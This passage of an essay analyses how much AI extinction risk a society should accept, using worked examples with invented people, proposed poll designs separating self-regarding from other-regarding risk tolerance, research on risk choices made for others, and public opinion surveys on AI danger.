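The hope of glory is harder to exclude, because a founder's wish for fame is neither hostile nor mainly about other people. If he would be just as eager to become famous as the politician who banned AI, then excluding his hope of fame for building it would, for consistency, require excluding the hope of fame for banning it too. Some of what he wants may come at other people's expense, as when his fame leaves a rival unknown or his influence gives others less control over their lives. But society can count those losses directly without ignoring his gain.

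A better reason to worry about ambitious founders is that they may make the decision themselves. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to choose for everyone. They think these people's public careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may also push them into the gamble. Humanity could then act as though it were much less cautious than the average person. Excluding glory from a total would not prevent this if nobody consulted the total. Taking the decision away from people with a large personal stake would help, and judges already step aside from cases in which they have an interest.

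Ben's wish for superintelligence is the hardest for a cautious person to exclude fairly. He isn't hostile, and if he wants it for the sake of the AI minds that would exist, the total leaves out their years, as it does posterity's. In that case, the argument for keeping concern for posterity also supports keeping his wish, unless there is a separate reason to think such minds couldn't have interests. Including both gives a threshold of 62.8%.

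The facts may still favour caution even if Ben's wish counts in full. Suppose that refusing now leaves a 75% chance that someone will later build superintelligence without danger to humanity, though too late to help Ann, Ben or Cara. Ben then loses only a quarter of the 200 years he attaches to its creation, so the threshold falls to about 38%.

Concern for posterity may also raise the accepted risk. If humanity had only a 20% chance of surviving without AI, and nobody shared Ben's wish, keeping that concern would raise the threshold from 59% to 69.5%. Someone who keeps it on principle would have to accept the higher figure.

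## Can people's tolerance for their own risk be measured separately?

A government that wanted to count only people's tolerance for their own risk couldn't measure it with an ordinary vote. If people vote on an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone, a dying patient and a misanthrope may both vote yes for different reasons, and people who vote no may differ in their reasons too. Each vote shows only whether that person's overall risk threshold is above or below 10%.

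Asking people for their threshold is more precise but doesn't distinguish between their reasons for it. Ann might answer 40% because she loves Cara, while a woman who cares about nobody else might give the same answer because she expects AI to lengthen her remaining life by only two-thirds.

### Three versions of one gamble

A pollster could separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others by offering each person three versions of a gamble with the same odds and benefit. The pollster would raise the risk in each version until the person refuses. The table uses invented answers for a person called Ann. In the private version, a medical treatment gives Ann another 100 years of life if it works and kills her immediately if it fails.

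| Version | Who could die | What the answer reflects | Ann's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private treatment | Ann alone | What she wants for herself | 92% |
| Shared gamble | Everyone, including Ann | What she wants for herself, other people and humanity | 40% |
| Gamble for others | Everyone else (Ann will die tonight whatever society decides) | What she wants for other people and humanity | 27% |

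Ann's thresholds for the private treatment and the shared gamble differ by 52 points because of what she wants for others. The gamble for others makes it possible to work out how much those wishes weigh with her. Suppose she values refusal at a₀ for her own sake and b₀ for the sake of others, values success at a₁ and b₁, and gives extinction a value of zero. Her thresholds for the private treatment (P), the gamble for others (O) and the shared gamble (S) are then

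P = 1 − a₀/a₁

O = 1 − b₀/b₁

S = 1 − (a₀ + b₀)/(a₁ + b₁)

It follows that

S = (1 − w)P + wO, where w = b₁/(a₁ + b₁)

The shared threshold, S, is a weighted average of the other two, P and O. The weight on O, w, is the share of a successful outcome's value that Ann attaches to other people and humanity. Her w is (P − S)/(P − O) = 52/65, or 80%.

The calculation wouldn't work if Ben gave 60% in all three versions, because any value of w would fit his answers and the pollster couldn't tell how much he cares about others. The formula also fails for a misanthrope who welcomes extinction, though the pollster could still recognize him from answers such as 80% alone, 95% when everyone shares the risk, and 100% when he has nothing to lose. If a person's shared threshold isn't between the other two, the pollster should suspect that they doubted the odds in one version or misunderstood it.

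Two more versions of the question could separate concerns that the gamble for others still combines. In one, the pollster adds that everyone affected has agreed to the gamble. If Ann's threshold then rises, some of her earlier caution came from a belief that people should not face such a risk without consent. In the other, each person's survival depends on a separate draw, so humanity is almost certain to continue. A rise in this version would reflect her wish for humanity to survive.

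Even the private treatment may not isolate what people want for themselves. A mother might refuse it because she worries about leaving her children without her, which wouldn't happen if everyone died together. A man might not want another century if all his friends will be dead, but welcome one they could share. The pollster could reduce both problems by saying that the children would be well looked after and that everyone else will live just as long whatever the respondent chooses.

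### What could distort the answers

Respondents may not believe the odds the pollster gives them. Suppose Ben cares about nobody else but thinks AI is twice as dangerous as the pollster says. He would accept the private treatment at risks up to 60% but refuse the AI at any stated risk above 30%, and the pollster would mistake his distrust for concern about other people. Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees of a Harvard event on the subject gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The pollster could ask for each respondent's own estimate, or describe the danger without mentioning AI.

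People may also dislike the benefit. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. Of those polled, 65% rejected a world without work and 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. If Ben thought a year in such a world was worth half a year in today's world, his threshold would fall from 60% to 20% for entirely self-regarding reasons. A question about a private treatment that gave him a century in today's world would not detect this. To keep the benefit the same, the pollster would have to set all three versions in the same future.

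People's wish to look good probably affects their answers about the gamble for others most, since few want to seem careless with strangers' lives. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* suggests that people who choose for others also fear blame, which makes them favour sure gains and avoid sure losses more than they would for themselves. Anonymity might help, and so might giving each version to a different group so that nobody notices the comparison. With separate groups, though, the pollster could compare only averages and couldn't calculate w for any individual.

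Strategic answers are harder to prevent, because a filter gives people a reason to lie. Suppose society asks Ann, Ben, and Cara's parents for their private thresholds and adopts the middle one. If they answer honestly with 92%, 60% and 25%, the limit is 60%. But Ann wants society to accept no more than 40%. If she gives 40% as her private threshold, that becomes the middle answer and she gets the limit she wants. If society had asked for her overall threshold instead, she could have got the same result by telling the truth. Experimenters often encourage honesty by carrying out one of the participants' choices for real, but nobody could ethically do that with a lethal gamble.

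### Choosing risks for other people

*I can take the risk, but you should be safe* gives the example of a traveller deciding whether to sit next to a sick passenger or ask for another seat. People often choose differently in such cases when somebody else faces the danger. Researchers have tested this in many experiments that, in effect, compare the gambles people take for themselves with those they take for others.

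*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It included only studies in which people chose for themselves and for others who had no say, and left out studies of advice. The table gives the average differences, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual choices vary. A positive number means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

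| Kind of choice | Average difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.01 | No clear difference |
| Money | +0.01 | No clear difference |
| Relationships | +0.55 | More risk for others |
| Medical | −0.27 | Less risk for others |
| Gains only | +0.06 | No clear difference |
| Gains with a possible loss | +0.10 | No clear difference |
| Losses only | −0.26 | Less risk for others |
| Losses with a possible gain | −0.30 | Less risk for others |

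The medical studies come closest to a threat to life, and their average difference is small. In the natalizumab survey, patients rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 10. At the highest risk, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations would have been about 0.9 points on that scale. All the medical choices were hypothetical, and Batteux and colleagues suggest that participants may have been protecting their self-image or following social norms. None of the medical studies asked anyone to choose for a group.

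How a pollster describes the AI gamble could also affect people's answers. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, everyone is already dying and AI offers a chance of rescue, so the gamble is a loss with a possible gain. A healthy young person might see it as a gain with a possible loss. The table suggests that people would be more cautious for others than for themselves only under Bostrom's description. But the results for losses with a possible gain all seem to come from medical studies, so the extra caution may be due to the medical subject rather than the description.

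The other large review, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found a small average difference. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, puts that average at 0.10 standard deviations but reports differences from −0.66 to −0.78 in studies of high-stakes hypothetical scenarios.

Mayiwar looked for such differences in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital staff. Participants chose between a safe and a risky option in a work situation, such as a pension investment or a round of layoffs. None of the situations put a life at risk. Some participants chose for themselves and others for a client or colleague. The two groups did not differ consistently, although both took more risk when the same outcomes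 were described as losses. The first three experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 or more, so they count against a gap as large as 0.66 in choices of this kind but could easily have missed one the size of the medical average.

### From money to lives

Most of the studies that Batteux and colleagues combined concerned money, usually in small amounts. A later paper by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money are at stake?*, tested whether larger sums would produce the caution seen in medical choices. In one experiment, 120 people in Britain chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with the same expected value. Half considered hypothetical sums of up to £100 and the other half sums of up to £1 million. Participants chose the gamble 34% of the time for a stranger and 29% for themselves. The difference appeared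 for gains but not for losses.

A second experiment, with 276 people and real bonus payments, used sums of up to £10 or £50. Analysing both experiments together, Batteux and colleagues found that people took more risk for others than for themselves with the larger sums (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations) but not with the smaller ones. In medical decisions, by contrast, people are more cautious for others when the outcome is serious and show no difference when it is trivial.

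Other experiments with money had different results. *Risk taking on behalf of others* (2020) found that people tended to take slightly less risk with other people's money than with their own. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), people choosing between possible gains were more cautious for others than for themselves when they learned the odds by experience, but not when they read a description of them. The result for descriptions is more relevant to AI, because nobody can learn the odds of extinction by experience.

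People are sometimes cautious on others' behalf for unkind reasons. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019) found that people were more cautious for others only when the risky option paid more on average, so their caution cost the other person money. They used a separate set of choices to classify participants as pro-social or anti-social, and attribute the extra caution to anti-social motives. A low threshold in the gamble for others might likewise come from someone who doesn't want other people to enjoy long lives he will miss. Harsanyi would exclude that wish, but we couldn't tell from the three thresholds alone whether a low one came from that wish or from love.

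Small bets therefore tell us very little about extinction. A stranger who loses £10 can earn it back or be compensated, and the experimenter can run the bet again. Larger stakes also seem to push medical and financial choices in opposite directions, so we can't reliably extrapolate from £10 to eight billion lives. The medical studies are a better guide. They suggest that many people would be somewhat more cautious with other people's lives than with their own, but not how much less extinction risk they would accept as a result.

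### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied people's concern for humanity's future more directly. It surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Most participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The paper classed people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

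Some participants saw a different version of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| If humanity survives, the future is far better than today | 77% | 67% | 77% |

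The low figures in the first row don't show that most people care little about humanity's future. In a population of eight billion, the first 80% would be 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20% would be 1.6 billion. To call the second step worse, a person must think the end of humanity is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as 4 billion deaths would still agree with the majority that the first step is worse.

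Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara represent the world and judge deaths by the years lost. Together they have 123 years left without AI, so the dividing line is 60% of that, or about 74 years. Society's threshold would be 59% if they placed no value on humanity's continuation, and about 47% if they valued it at 74 years in total. So the typical unprompted answer is compatible with any threshold between 47% and 59%, and the minority's answer with any threshold below 47%. This assumes that humanity is safe without AI and that nobody wants superintelligence for its own sake.

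The answers also changed a great deal when participants received more information. Reminding people about future generations would probably lower their threshold for the shared gamble, but their private threshold should stay the same. Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences is a reason to include the reminder. Schubert and colleagues think unprompted answers partly reflect a failure to consider the long term, and they found that more reflective participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Among 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, a large majority found extinction uniquely bad even without a prompt.

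Schubert and colleagues asked people how bad extinction would be, but didn't ask what chance of it they would accept. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and on average respondents felt strongly that it needs to be prevented. Someone could hold both views and still accept a 2% or even a 20% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer.

### What polls on AI have asked

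Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Concern depends on both how likely people think the danger is and how much risk they would accept, so this figure doesn't measure their risk tolerance separately.

Public First polled Americans online for Politico in mid-September. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that some 37% would take the risk to keep America ahead in AI, while 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer. It also reported that 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted to continue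 because of the benefits.

Answers to these questions can reflect patriotism, fear for oneself and concern for others, and the questions don't give a probability. According to Sputnik, 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Even Ann, who would accept a 92% risk for her own sake, would want a pause if she believed that.

Other survey questions are explicitly about society. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 34% of respondents said the potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential risks to society, down from 45% in 2024. If Goodin is right about how people vote, many respondents answered this question as citizens, so their answers would be of little use to anyone counting only self-regarding preferences.

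The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until developers can show that it is safe and under control. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its figure combines people who would accept a very safe AI with people who would accept none. Wording may explain some of the differences between polls. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

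None of these polls measured how much risk people would accept, and no published study appears to have compared people's answers when an AI gamble risks only their own lives with their answers when it risks everyone's. A government that wanted to count only people's preferences about risk to themselves would therefore have to calculate them from life expectancy, as Bostrom did, and add an assumption about how much people dislike gambling with their lives. Medical studies could inform that assumption, but the myeloma patients in one study would accept an 8% risk of death for two more years without a relapse, while people considering the AI gamble might hope for another century of life.
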